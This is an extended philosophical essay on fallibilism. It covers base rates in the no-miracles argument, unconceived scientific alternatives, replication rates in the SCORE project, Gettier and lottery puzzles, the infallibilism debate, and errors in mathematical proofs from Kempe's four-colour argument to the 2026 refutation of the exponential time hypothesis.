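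Magnus and Callender think that realists cannot establish that many current theories are true without making the miracle argument pointless. If realists have independent grounds for this claim, they do not need the argument, and if they have none, they are assuming what they set out to prove.

Philosophers have offered at least two replies. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. The base rate among well-established theories may well be high, but then most of the reason to believe them comes from the evidence that established them. Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, defend a version that starts from how often theories in a field succeed. If false theories succeed 5% of the time and only 1% of a field's theories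 are true, about 6% of its theories will succeed. If 60% succeed instead, about 58% must be true, and a successful theory has a 96% chance of being true. The reasoning is correct, but it requires counting failures as well as successes. Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone can do this, because the theories in textbooks are there largely because they succeeded.

They recommend giving up general arguments about science and looking at the evidence for particular things, such as atoms. The base rate matters less there because evidence can accumulate. In the example with 595 successful theories, if a second test is independent of the first and again only 5% of false theories pass, all 100 true theories and about 25 false ones remain. The chance that a remaining theory is true rises to 80%, and after a third such test it is nearly 99%. This reasoning depends on the tests being independent. Newton's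 theory passed thousands of tests, but most concerned slow objects in weak gravity, where it was bound to keep passing.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Duhem warned that physicists who support a theory by eliminating its rivals can never be sure they have listed them all. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argued that the history of science bears this out, because scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that later replaced their own, even though the evidence they already had supported those later theories about equally well. We therefore have reason to think that our own theories have serious alternatives nobody has thought of.

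Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass on the parent's features. His cousin Francis Galton tested this by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours, and found no effect on their offspring. Darwin replied that he had never said the particles travelled in the blood. Stanford argues that Darwin did not consider the kind of explanation biologists now accept, that parent and child resemble each other because both developed from the same line of inherited material.

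The strength of the argument depends on how well an unknown theory would have predicted the evidence. Suppose a scientist gives a credence of 0.15 to each of four known theories and 0.40 to the possibility that the truth is something else. Experiments refute three of the four, and the survivor predicted all the results. If those results were just as likely under an unknown theory, her credence in the survivor should be 0.15/0.55, or 27%. If they had only a one-in-ten chance under an unknown theory, it should be 0.15/0.19, or 79%. Successful predictions that are precise and surprising therefore support a theory even against rivals nobody has thought of, though the one-in-ten figure is only an estimate.

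Critics of Stanford argue that there are far more scientists now than in Darwin's day, so they should overlook fewer possibilities. Stanford has replied that peer review and competition for grants discourage scientists from exploring unusual possibilities. Neither side has shown how large these effects are. Stanford's argument is also weaker where scientists no longer rely on eliminating rival theories. For example, Darwin inferred his hereditary particles from patterns of resemblance, but biologists now read and edit DNA directly.

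### How much of science is recent

In *How the growth of science ends theory change*, Fahrbach (2011) argues that the examples in the pessimistic induction come from the wrong period. The number of scientific articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. Fahrbach calculates that scientists have done at least 95% of all scientific work since 1915 and at least 80% since 1950. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list before 1915, during the first 5% of scientific work. In Fahrbach's view, we can infer little from that period about theories that have survived the other 95%.

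He uses the theory of light to show why the old rate of theory change can't be projected forward. He counts at least four changes in that theory between 1600 and 1915, when scientists in all fields published about three million articles. At that rate of more than one change per million articles, the six million articles now published every year would bring more than six revolutions a year in a single field, and nothing like that happens. His list of theories that have stayed in place includes evolution, the periodic table, the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease, and the past ice ages. He leaves out fundamental physics, which he thinks needs separate treatment.

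Steady exponential growth is a problem for this argument. If scientific work doubles every 20 years, then at any date about 80% of it was done in the previous 46 years. A physicist in 1890 could have made the same point and added that Newton's mechanics had stood for two centuries, but he would have been wrong to conclude that it was exactly true. The realist can reply that the absolute amount of testing matters, not the recent share, and that there has been vastly more testing since 1890. A chemist or biologist who made the same argument in 1890 would have done fairly well, since evolution, the periodic table and the germ theory of disease were already widely accepted.

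If we judge stability by today's best theories, we are also likely to pick the ones that have survived. A fairer test would start with the theories that experts considered secure in 1950. Most geologists then rejected continental drift, and for decades afterwards most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and acid rather than bacteria. Fahrbach allows for one or two exceptions among the most successful theories, and admits that "most successful" still needs a precise definition. He has shown that Laudan's examples are old, but not that revision has almost stopped.

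Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, proposed a more definite criterion in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). Roughly, a claim is safe from revision if the relevant scientists form a large and diverse international community and at least 95% of them would call it an established fact, without hedging. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer meets this test. The rejection of continental drift probably would not have, since Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa were prominent defenders of drift. Like Fahrbach, Vickers treats fundamental physics as a special case because it is especially prone to underdetermination.

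People can apply this criterion without hindsight and without judging the evidence themselves. It depends on scientists being free to disagree, as Mill said of all confidence in opinions. Most physicists of 1880 would probably have called the ether an established fact, and a defender of the criterion has to exclude that case by saying that their community was too small or too uniform. But large international communities of specialists have existed only since about the middle of the twentieth century, so few of their agreements have had even a hundred years in which to fail. Meeting the criterion is good evidence that a claim will last, but "future-proof" is a stronger term than a fallibilist should accept.

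### Retesting 274 findings

Journals keep a record of the findings they publish, though nobody has a list of all the theories scientists have considered. The SCORE project, funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, sampled published findings from the social and behavioural sciences and retested some of them. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report repeating tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, which 54 journals published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to psychology. They used new data, obtained the original materials where they could, and had other researchers review their plans in advance.

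The team counted a replication as successful if its result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. A significant result is one that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if there were no real effect. By this measure, 55.1% of the claims replicated. Some papers contributed several claims, and when the team gave each paper equal weight, the rate was 49.3%. For about 10% of papers, the replication found a significant effect with an opposing pattern, and for about 40% it found no significant effect.

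The effects were also smaller in the replications. When possible, the team expressed them as correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6% to 1%.

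Some shrinkage would occur even if every researcher had been honest and careful, because SCORE retested only positive results. The median original study had 206 participants. In a study of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, only about 30% of such studies will find a significant result, and all of those in the right direction will overstate the effect by more than a third. Journals make this worse by favouring positive results. In a subsample of 200 papers, the team estimated that about 90% of reported results were significant.

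The project also checked findings without collecting new data, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) from the Center for Open Science, which coordinated much of the work. Repeating the original analysis on the same data gave at least approximately the same result for 74% of the 143 papers that researchers could test. In another part of the project, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers in whatever way they thought best, and they reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. A finding can therefore depend on the analyst's choices as well as on who happened to take part in the study.

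The centre notes that the results may not apply to newer work, because many journals have since begun to require researchers to share data and code. The team also could not retest a random sample of papers, since some studies were too expensive to repeat and no researchers were willing to repeat others. Still, the rate is close to that of earlier projects, which replicated about half of the findings they tested.

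### What one replication can show

The team scored success in thirteen ways, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure. A pair of studies with the median figures, an original correlation of 0.25 from 206 people and a replication of 0.10 from 545 people, shows how measures can disagree. The replication is significant, so it succeeded by the usual measure. The pooled correlation from the two studies is about 0.14 and also significant, so it succeeded by that measure too. But the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit its data reasonably well, runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes the original 0.25, so it failed by a third measure.

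The measures test different things. Pooling gave the highest rate in SCORE, partly because it includes the original positive result, which had already been selected for significance. The measure based on the replication's confidence interval gave the lowest, because it requires the original figure to be about right. Which measure someone prefers will depend on whether they want to know if a teaching method helps at all or if it helps enough to justify its cost.

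Even with an agreed measure, one original study and one replication are often not enough to settle whether a finding has replicated. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, simulated studies with the characteristics of the SCORE data and found that none of the usual methods reliably identifies success at typical sample sizes. He then reanalysed the SCORE data with methods that combine the two studies and correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, he could reject the hypothesis of no effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, but the estimated effects were much closer to the replication results than to the original ones.

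This is more encouraging than 49.3% only if the question is whether any effect exists. With a large enough sample, researchers can detect effects too small to be useful.

A calculation shows how much a replication should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a published effect is real, with a correlation of 0.10, or that there is no effect. A replication with 545 people would find a significant effect in the right direction about 65% of the time if the effect is real and 2.5% of the time if it is not. Her credence should rise from 50% to 96% if the replication succeeds and fall to 26% if it fails, which is far from a refutation. Tyner and colleagues stress that neither outcome is decisive, and conclude that the problem to solve is overconfidence in published claims rather than failed replication itself.

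People can often tell in advance which findings are weak. The Center for Open Science reports that human forecasters predicted replication outcomes with 76% to 78% accuracy by their best measures, while three automated systems were not consistently effective. Tyner reports in *Predicting Replicability Challenge* that automated methods did somewhat better in the final round of a later competition. Among 41 claims about health behaviour, 61% of those the methods rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest.

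### Findings and textbook theories

The 49.3% does not apply to the germ theory of disease or the periodic table. Most of the findings in SCORE rested on one team's data and analysis, and journals had selected them partly because they were positive. Chemists rely on the periodic table in every reaction they study, and as Fahrbach points out, they would have noticed if elements had appeared or vanished. The table has been tested an enormous number of times, often by people who were not trying to confirm it. A new result in psychology does not deserve the same confidence just because both are "science".

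Findings and theories also tend to fail in different ways. A finding that fails to replicate may never have reflected a real effect, but when scientists abandon a long-successful theory, most of the observations it explained usually remain, and the new theory explains them differently. Repeating those observations cannot show that the old theory was wrong. Astronomers who believed that the sun circled the Earth could confirm every morning that it rose. Light shining straight onto a glass surface still loses about 4% to reflection, as Fresnel's formulas predicted, although physicists gave up the ether he assumed more than a century ago.

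## Knowledge without certainty: the dispute from 1963 to 2026

When a published finding fails to replicate, people say that the researchers thought they knew something but did not. People who say this assume that nobody can know a falsehood. Most epistemologists agree, and also accept the modern fallibilist thesis that a person can know something on grounds she could also have had if it were false. Since 1963 they have argued about whether this combination works.

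### A stopped clock

A woman sees that a tower clock reads noon and concludes that it is noon. She is right, but the clock stopped at twelve some time ago. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, since tower clocks usually work, but few people would say she knows the time. The example comes from Bertrand Russell. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published two similar cases, which persuaded most philosophers that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

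Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that fallibilists can never eliminate such cases, because if someone can have excellent grounds for a false belief, we can always change the story so that some unrelated fact makes the belief true. Leite replies that fallibilists can add the condition that, if the belief is true, its truth must not be an accident relative to the believer's grounds. The woman in the square fails this condition. She would have met it if the clock had been running, even though clocks sometimes stop. Leite, for example, believes that his yard has moles because his lawn is in a sorry state. This evidence does not guarantee that the belief is true, but its truth is not an accident relative to that evidence.

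The reply shows that fallible grounds need not make every true belief a matter of luck. But it does not define knowledge, because we still need to explain what makes a belief true by accident. Duncan Pritchard proposed in 2005 that someone knows a thing only if, in most situations close to the actual one, she would believe it only when it was true. The woman fails this test, since she would have been wrong if she had crossed the square ten minutes later. But philosophers disagree about which situations count as close, and after sixty years they have no agreed definition of knowledge. Infallibilists avoid the problem because certainty leaves no room for luck, but many of them must deny that someone who reads a working clock knows the time.

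### "I know it, but I might be wrong"

In *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), the American philosopher David Lewis asked fallibilists to listen afresh to their own view: "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error." He thought this sounded wrong. The sentence "I know that it is noon, but it might not be" sounds even worse.

Patrick Rysiew and others answer that such sentences may be true but misleading to say. A person who mentions a possible error usually implies that it deserves attention, which clashes with her claim to know. Stoutenburg's *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically* (2022) rejects this kind of explanation. One reason for doubt is that such sentences still sound odd when nobody is asserting them, as in "Suppose that she knows it is noon and that, for all she knows, it is one o'clock."

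Stanley (2005), in *Fallibilism And Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, gave a better reply, which Leite also defends. In these sentences, "might" normally means that nothing the speaker knows rules the possibility out. If she knows that it is noon, "it might not be noon" is false, so "I know that it is noon, but it might not be noon" contradicts itself. Fallibilists can agree, because they claim that she can know it is noon on grounds that do not entail it. They need only accept "I know that it is noon, but I would have the same evidence if the clock had stopped", which is odd but not contradictory. *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism* (2023) also treats the original sentences as contradictory and finds this compatible with knowing things on grounds that do not entail them, but it concludes that whatever we know must be certain for us.

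After 300 clean bolts, the inspector's credence that more than 1% of the batch is defective was 4.9%. Suppose that the batch is good and that she knows it. On Stanley's account, she can no longer say that the batch might be bad, yet she still gives that a probability of 4.9%. Dylan Dodd argued in 2011 that this makes no sense, because if knowing something excludes the possibility of error, and anything impossible has zero probability, then whatever we know has a probability of 1. *A Tale of Two Fallibilists* (2012) replies that a fallibilist can reject one of these two assumptions by adopting a suitable account of possibility, for instance one on which something we know to be false may keep a small probability. That is a real drawback, and at 4.9% it is natural to say that the inspector does not yet know that the batch is good.

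### Lottery tickets and parked cars

Requiring a higher probability does not solve every problem. In 1961 Henry Kyburg argued against the rule that we should accept whatever follows from what we have accepted, using the example of a lottery in which each ticket will probably lose but one must win. Anyone who treats belief as a matter of degree will also give up that rule.

The lottery is harder to explain when the question is what someone knows. Suppose a woman's ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place but she has not heard the result. Most people would say she does not know that she has lost. She then reads in a newspaper that her team won yesterday. Most people would say she knows this, even if the paper misprints one score in 10,000, which makes her belief about the team a hundred times more likely to be wrong than her belief that her ticket lost.

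A plausible explanation is that knowledge requires grounds that depend on the fact in question. If her team had lost, the newspaper would almost certainly have said so, but the odds she relies on would have been the same if her ticket had won. Similarly, if the defect rate were 1.5%, the inspector would almost certainly have found a defect among 300 bolts, so her evidence depends on the rate. But her evidence would be the same whether or not the next untested bolt is defective. She may therefore know that the rate is no higher than 1%, of which she is 95% confident, without knowing that the next bolt will pass, of which she is 99.7% confident.

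Much of what we ordinarily claim to know depends on things we have only statistical reason to believe. In Jonathan Vogel's example, a man who parked his car a few hours ago seems to know where it is. If it is there, nobody has stolen it. But some cars are stolen every day, and his only evidence that his was not is that thefts are rare. Some philosophers, including Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske, concluded that we can know something without knowing what obviously follows from it. Others would say that he does know that nobody has stolen the car, but they then have to explain why he does not know that his lottery ticket has lost, which he also has only statistical reason to believe. Leite calls the lottery problem arguably the most important challenge facing fallibilism, and no solution has won general acceptance since.

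David Papineau thinks we should stop caring about the difference. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* quotes him complaining that concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistical evidence. A jury may convict on the word of a witness who is right 95% of the time, yet acquit when statistics alone make guilt 99% likely. If the numbers are correct, juries with this preference will convict more innocent people. A defender of the jury can answer that a witness's testimony depends on what the defendant did, whereas the statistics would be the same if he were innocent.

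### A thousand claims in one book

In 1965 David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in her book but apologises in the preface for the errors it must contain. If the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, about ten are probably false, and the chance that all are true is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. She seems right to believe each claim and also to believe that at least one is false.

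Unlike a lottery, which must have a winning ticket, the book might contain no errors. Suppose it has none, and the author knows each of its 1,000 claims. She can then deduce that they are all true. If deduction from known premises always yields knowledge, she knows something that has a 0.004% chance of being true on her evidence, which is absurd.

The best reply is that risks add up. A conclusion deduced from one premise is at least as probable as that premise, but a conclusion deduced from several premises can be less probable than any of them. Suppose knowledge requires a probability of at least 95%, and each of the author's claims is 99% probable and independent of the others. She can then combine five claims (95.1%) but not six (94.1%), so she may know every claim in the book without knowing that the book is free of errors. Climenhaga, in *A Cumulative Case Argument for Infallibilism*,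 counts this against fallibilism, because we expect people to gain knowledge by putting together what they know. Certainties can be combined without limit, since their joint probability is always 1. But an argument with more premises has more places to go wrong, and a theory of knowledge ought to reflect that.

Expecting an error somewhere is not a reason to give up any particular claim. In *Applications of small-e empiricism*, Norton (2026) considers 810 people aged 20, each with a one-in-810 chance of dying within a year. If each infers every morning that he will survive the day, they make 295,650 inferences in a year, and about one will be false. Yet none of them has any reason to expect to die today. The book's author is in the same position, except that she can reduce her errors by checking. If she raised the probability of each claim to 99.9%, she would expect only one mistake, and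 the chance of having made none would be about 37%.

### Why not ignore evidence against what you know?

Saul Kripke raised a fifth problem in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the next year. If I know something is true, any evidence against it is misleading, because it points towards a falsehood. I should not let misleading evidence influence me, so once I know something, I should ignore all evidence against it. A fallibilist cannot accept this, since she thinks people should remain willing to change their minds even about things they know.

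Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose the inspector knows that her batch is good, and customers then complain about broken bolts. If such complaints are a hundred times as likely with a bad batch as with a good one, her credence that the batch is good should fall from 95% to 16%. She no longer knows that it is good, even if it is and the broken bolts came from another supplier. Before the complaints arrived, she could have inferred that any complaints would be misleading, but once they arrive she no longer has the knowledge that inference depended on.

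This explains why she must not dismiss the complaints, but not why she should be willing to receive them. While she still knows that the batch is good, she could refuse to open customers' letters because they could only lead her away from the truth. Similarly, a friend once begged Peirce not to read a newspaper that might change his mind. But an inspector with a bad batch and 300 clean bolts would reason in exactly the same way and remain wrong. Since neither inspector can tell which position she is in, both do better to open the letters.

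The paradox is worse for anyone who thinks knowledge requires a probability of 1. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can lower a credence of 1, just as no number of heads could raise Ruth's credence of zero that the coin was biased. Someone who holds this view has to explain how people can lose certainties as well as gain them. A fallibilist, however, can treat a question as settled and still reopen it later. *Truth, fallibility and the growth of knowledge* (2010) quotes John Dewey's view that a settled result is one we can use in further inquiry, which may also lead us to revise it.

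### The return of infallibilism

In 1988 Stewart Cohen wrote that epistemologists accepted fallibilism almost universally. Jessica Brown later saw infallibilism gaining support and wrote *Fallibilism: Evidence and Knowledge* (2018) to oppose it. Infallibilism appeals to philosophers partly because its defenders have found ways to avoid the conclusion that nobody knows anything.

Lewis did so by letting the standard for knowledge shift. On his definition, a person knows something if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, apart from "those possibilities that we are properly ignoring". We may ordinarily ignore Descartes's demon, so people know that they have hands. But we may not ignore a possibility that resembles the actual situation in the relevant way. A lottery player therefore cannot ignore the possibility that her ticket won, because her ticket is just like the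 one that did. We also cannot ignore the possibility that the tower clock has stopped at the wrong time, because that is too much like what happened in the square. Once we mention a possibility, we are no longer ignoring it, which explains why "I know it, but I might be wrong" sounds false.

The theory handles several puzzles at once, but it makes knowledge easy to lose. If a colleague mentions that the gauge could be stuck, the inspector can no longer truthfully say that she knows the batch is good, although she has learned nothing new about the gauge. Lewis accepted this, and called knowledge elusive for that reason. Norton objects that deciding what we may ignore is itself a fallible inductive judgement, so the theory cannot deliver infallible knowledge of the world. His objection seems correct, and it raises the question of whether Lewis was really an infallibilist. Lewis describes a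 person who has knowledge even though her evidence leaves some possibilities of error open, and most fallibilists describe knowledge in the same way.

In *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that knowledge is a basic mental state and that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows. If a woman learns from a working clock that it is noon, that fact becomes part of her evidence. Its probability on her evidence is 1, since the probability of anything given itself is 1. A woman looking at a stopped clock does not have this evidence, even though she cannot tell that it has stopped. On this view, people can know a great deal on evidence that rules out error. Climenhaga points out that scientists and statisticians often speak of evidence as knowledge, for example when they call the evidence they already have "background knowledge".

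Brown argues that infallibilists who want to avoid scepticism must say that whatever we know is evidence for itself. But "it is noon" is not an acceptable answer when someone asks for your evidence that it is noon. Infallibilists have replied that the person is asking what persuaded you, and that a fact can justify a belief without having persuaded anyone of it. But the answer sounds just as bad when the person asks what justifies the belief. Brown's book also argues that fallibilists can explain the ways of speaking that infallibilists cite in support of their view. Kelp, Carter and Simion defend infallibilism against the book in *How to be an infallibilist*.

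Certainty in Williamson's sense also gives an inquirer little help. If two inspectors each test 300 bolts and find no defects, the one with the good batch might have evidence that makes its quality certain, while the one with the bad batch does not. Since neither can tell which of them has that evidence, both have the same reason to keep testing.

Climenhaga is willing to accept the skepticism that Lewis and Williamson tried to avoid. He grants, for the sake of argument, that infallibilism leaves us knowing only facts about our own minds and simple truths that we grasp directly. He still thinks it is the better theory because it explains so much of what we find natural to say about knowledge. For example, knowledge seems different in kind from a belief that nearly amounts to knowledge, but it is hard to see why moving from a probability of 89% to 90% should make such a difference. Fallibilists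 can reply that "know" may be vague, like "tall", with no exact point at which it begins to apply. And a theory on which nobody knows that smoking causes lung cancer makes most of our everyday claims to knowledge false, even if it fits the way we talk about knowledge. Philosophers also dispute whether the required level of support varies with what is at stake, and *Why purists should be infallibilists* (Hannon 2018) links this question to the one about infallibilism.

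In *Skepticism and Fallibilism* (2025), Jonathan Kvanvig asks what people would have to be like to have infallible knowledge. Salow (2026), reviewing the book under the same title, takes his answer to be that a believer's own powers would completely explain why her belief was true. Perfect eyesight might meet this standard, but induction is a problem because even a perfect reasoner can generalise from a misleading sample. Kvanvig imagines a machine that draws every reasonable conclusion from its data. He argues that if every truth leaves evidence that someone could find, the machine will make no mistakes as long as we use it only when it reaches an answer to every question.

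Salow gives a counterexample in which the world contains only 100 black ravens and one white one, and an observer has seen all the black ones but not the white one. She concludes that all ravens are black, which answers every question, but she is wrong because she has not yet found the white one. Salow sees no way to save the argument except by requiring that the observer already have all possible evidence, and then she would no longer be doing anything like induction. Kvanvig also treats ordinary knowledge as an approximation of the infallible kind. That part of his theory may still be useful, but the example shows that the infallible kind has little in common with empirical science.

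Christos Kyriacou argues that fallibilists reason in a circle. They reject infallibilism because it implies that we know very little, but he thinks their conviction that we know a great deal comes from cognitive biases. The criticism applies to both sides, since infallibilists rely just as heavily on their sense that some sentences sound wrong.

### Norton's Library of Truth

John Norton thinks the whole dispute rests on the mistake of including truth in the definition of knowledge, a case he made in drafts of November 2025 and revised in June 2026. *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* tells the story of a Library of Truth that stays empty because a guard turns away any work whose truth nobody can guarantee. The scholars who should have filled it secretly start a Library of the Well-Justified, which fills quickly and serves people for generations.

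Norton holds that any definition of knowledge must let us identify some results of our best science as knowledge. He thinks a definition requiring truth fails this test, because we can check only how well the evidence supports a result. If the woman who read noon on the stopped clock sees a second clock that also reads noon, she has more evidence. But one system may control all the clocks, and an engineer may have set them to noon while repairing it. We know that the first clock has stopped only because the person telling the story says so, and scientists have no such narrator. Norton would therefore require only strong inductive support for knowledge, or else stop using "knowledge" as a technical term. The stopped clock is then no longer a puzzle, because the woman had good evidence that turned out to be faulty and was right by luck.

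Norton (2025), in *Science Progresses with Gettier-Like Cases*, argues that such cases are common in science. In 1729 James Bradley explained why stars appear to shift slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion. He combined the speed of the Earth with the speed of light using Newton's rule, which relativity later showed to be wrong. But the Earth moves at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the two theories give angles differing by only about five parts in a billion.

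Two hundred years later, Edwin Hubble found that galaxies are receding from us at speeds proportional to their distance. He had judged the distances of nearby galaxies from pulsating stars, but he mistook one type of star for another, which made all his distances too small by roughly the same factor, six or seven. His figure for the rate of expansion was therefore about seven times too high, but he was right that speed is proportional to distance.

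*Gettier-Like Cases are Successes of Scientific Progress* (2026) adds, among others, Sadi Carnot's work on heat engines. In 1824 Carnot showed that the best possible efficiency of an engine depends only on the temperatures of its hot source and the cold body into which it discharges heat. He believed that heat is a fluid that does work by flowing from hot to cold without being used up. This is false, but it led him to include the cold body in his analysis, and every heat engine needs one. Someone who knew that engines turn heat into work might have supposed that a perfect engine would convert all of it and discharge none.

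These cases show that scientists can find important truths by faulty reasoning that later scientists can repair, but not that knowledge has nothing to do with truth. A defender of the usual definition can say that Hubble discovered the proportionality and that astronomers came to know it once they had corrected his distances. Norton himself observes that something in each scientist's method was right, so these successes were less accidental than that of the woman in the square.

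His main argument also treats the usual definition as more demanding than it is. Any evidence that bacteria cause cholera is equally evidence that it is true that they do. A scientist who may assert one claim may therefore assert the other, and add that she knows it. She could be mistaken, but she could be mistaken about the bacteria too. Leite, citing Richard Feldman, adds that a fallibilist can know that she knows something, as long as she does not start demanding certainty at the second step, as the guard at the Library of Truth does.

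If knowledge doesn't require truth, people can have known a theory that was later refuted. Physicists of the 1870s had what seemed excellent evidence for the ether, so on Norton's definition they knew that it existed, although it did not. Norton accepts that scientific knowledge has always included some falsehoods. He could instead say that the evidence for the ether was weaker than it seemed, because in his view the strength of an inductive inference depends on background facts, and the physicists were wrong about some of those. But then scientists can be as mistaken about whether a result has strong support as about whether it is true, so they still couldn't be certain which results count as knowledge.

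## Mathematics and logic: are proofs exempt from error? 1879 to 2026

Norton's argument concerns contingent claims, but mathematicians prove necessary ones. The usual definition of fallible grounds fails for every theorem, as it does for 2 + 2 = 4. By that definition, even a schoolboy who copied a theorem from his neighbour does not have fallible grounds for believing it. That can't be right, because mathematicians make mistakes and sometimes publish them.

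### Where the fallibility lies

*From Fallibilism to Foundherentism* (Migotti, 2018) traces how the British philosopher Susan Haack dealt in 1979 with a problem in stating fallibilism. "Any of our beliefs may be mistaken" causes trouble on two natural readings. If it means that every proposition could have been false, there are no necessary truths. If it means that, for all we know, every proposition is false, then nobody knows anything. Haack instead treated fallibilism as a claim about people's liability to error. 17 × 24 must equal 408, but someone who multiplies carelessly may believe that it equals 398. A confused person could even deny "I exist", though this is a weak sort of fallibility, since nobody who believes that she exists can be wrong.

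Hetherington in 1999 and Baron Reed in 2002 proposed that knowledge is fallible if the belief could have failed to be knowledge, whether or not it could have been false. Hetherington's test is whether the process behind a belief can produce false ones, and by that test the schoolboy's grounds are fallible. But the result depends on how broadly we describe what he did, since copying from neighbours often leads to error, while copying this theorem from this neighbour never could. The broader description seems right for someone who cannot tell good neighbours from bad ones, but that is hard to turn into a general rule, which is one reason to share Leite's doubts about such proposals.

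### Kempe's eleven years

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. He showed that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. If we shrink that region to a point, four colours are enough for the smaller map. Kempe then had to put the region back and find a colour for it.

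The region is easy to colour if its neighbours use only three colours. Suppose it has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. Kempe started from the red neighbour and followed every unbroken chain of red and blue regions leading from it. If no chain reached the blue neighbour, he swapped red and blue throughout the chains, which left no red neighbour, so the region could be red. If a chain did reach the blue neighbour, it separated the green neighbour from the yellow one, so he could swap green and yellow on one side of it instead.

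When a region had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two colour swaps. Each swap works by itself, but the first can break the chain that makes the second safe. Percy Heawood noticed this in 1890 and published a map of 25 regions on which Kempe's method fails. He could adapt Kempe's argument only to prove that five colours are enough.

The theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by extending Kempe's idea to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and they used a computer for much of the checking. So for eleven years mathematicians believed a necessary truth because of an argument that did not prove it. Like the woman who read noon on the stopped clock, they were right and had a good reason, but few people would say they knew. Accepting a competent mathematician's proof sometimes also leads to false beliefs. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that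 a convergent sum of continuous functions is always continuous, and five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out exceptions.

### Lakatos and the picture frame

Kempe used a formula of Leonhard Euler's to show that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. For a polyhedron with *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces, the formula is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Lakatos, who extended Popper's ideas to mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), used the history of this formula to argue that mathematicians, like scientists, proceed by guesses and refutations.

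He discussed Cauchy's proof, which starts by removing one face of the polyhedron and stretching the rest flat, as if it were made of rubber. *V* − *E* + *F* should now equal 1. Drawing diagonals until every face is a triangle doesn't change this total, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. The triangles are then removed one by one from the outside until only one is left. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

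Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, fails for some solids. A square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of one face gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. One can protect the formula by declaring that these solids are not polyhedra, but Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails. The frame cannot be stretched flat after one face is removed. The joined cubes can, but one of their faces is a ring, and a line drawn from its outer edge to its inner edge does not cut it in two. Mathematicians can then write both conditions into the theorem, and they understand it better as a result.

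Lakatos's example casts no doubt on 17 × 24 = 408. In finished mathematics the definitions are fixed, so the frame either counts as a polyhedron or doesn't, and the proof is either valid or not. One could argue that the formula was never in danger, because mathematicians had not yet decided what "polyhedron" meant. But choosing the definition is also part of the work, and a valid proof does not show that the definition captures what people had in mind.

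### The refuted hypothesis

Computer scientists also build on unproved claims. One was the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices, so ten more variables make an exhaustive search about a thousand times longer. ETH stated that there is some number *c* greater than 0 such that every method needs time 2^(*cn*). If so, a clever method might make *c* smaller, but the time would still grow exponentially.

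On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a method that escapes it, with a machine-checked proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time as 2 raised to a power of order *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), ignoring a much less significant factor. That power grows more slowly than *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another machine-checked refutation, and other researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

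ETH was therefore necessarily false all along, though the experts who believed it had inductive support for it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints two-year-old notes on why people believed similar conjectures. One of these conjectures is that no method can decide whether any three of *n* whole numbers add up to zero in substantially fewer than about *n*² steps. Many people had looked for a faster method without success, which the notes describe as "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting."

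Such failures are stronger evidence that no method exists if the search would probably have found any that did. Someone who starts out 50% confident that there is no method, and thinks the search had a one-in-ten chance of missing an existing one, should end up 91% confident. If the chance of missing it was one in two, she should end up only 67% confident. This chance is hard to estimate for methods nobody has thought of, as Stanford argued about unconceived theories in science.

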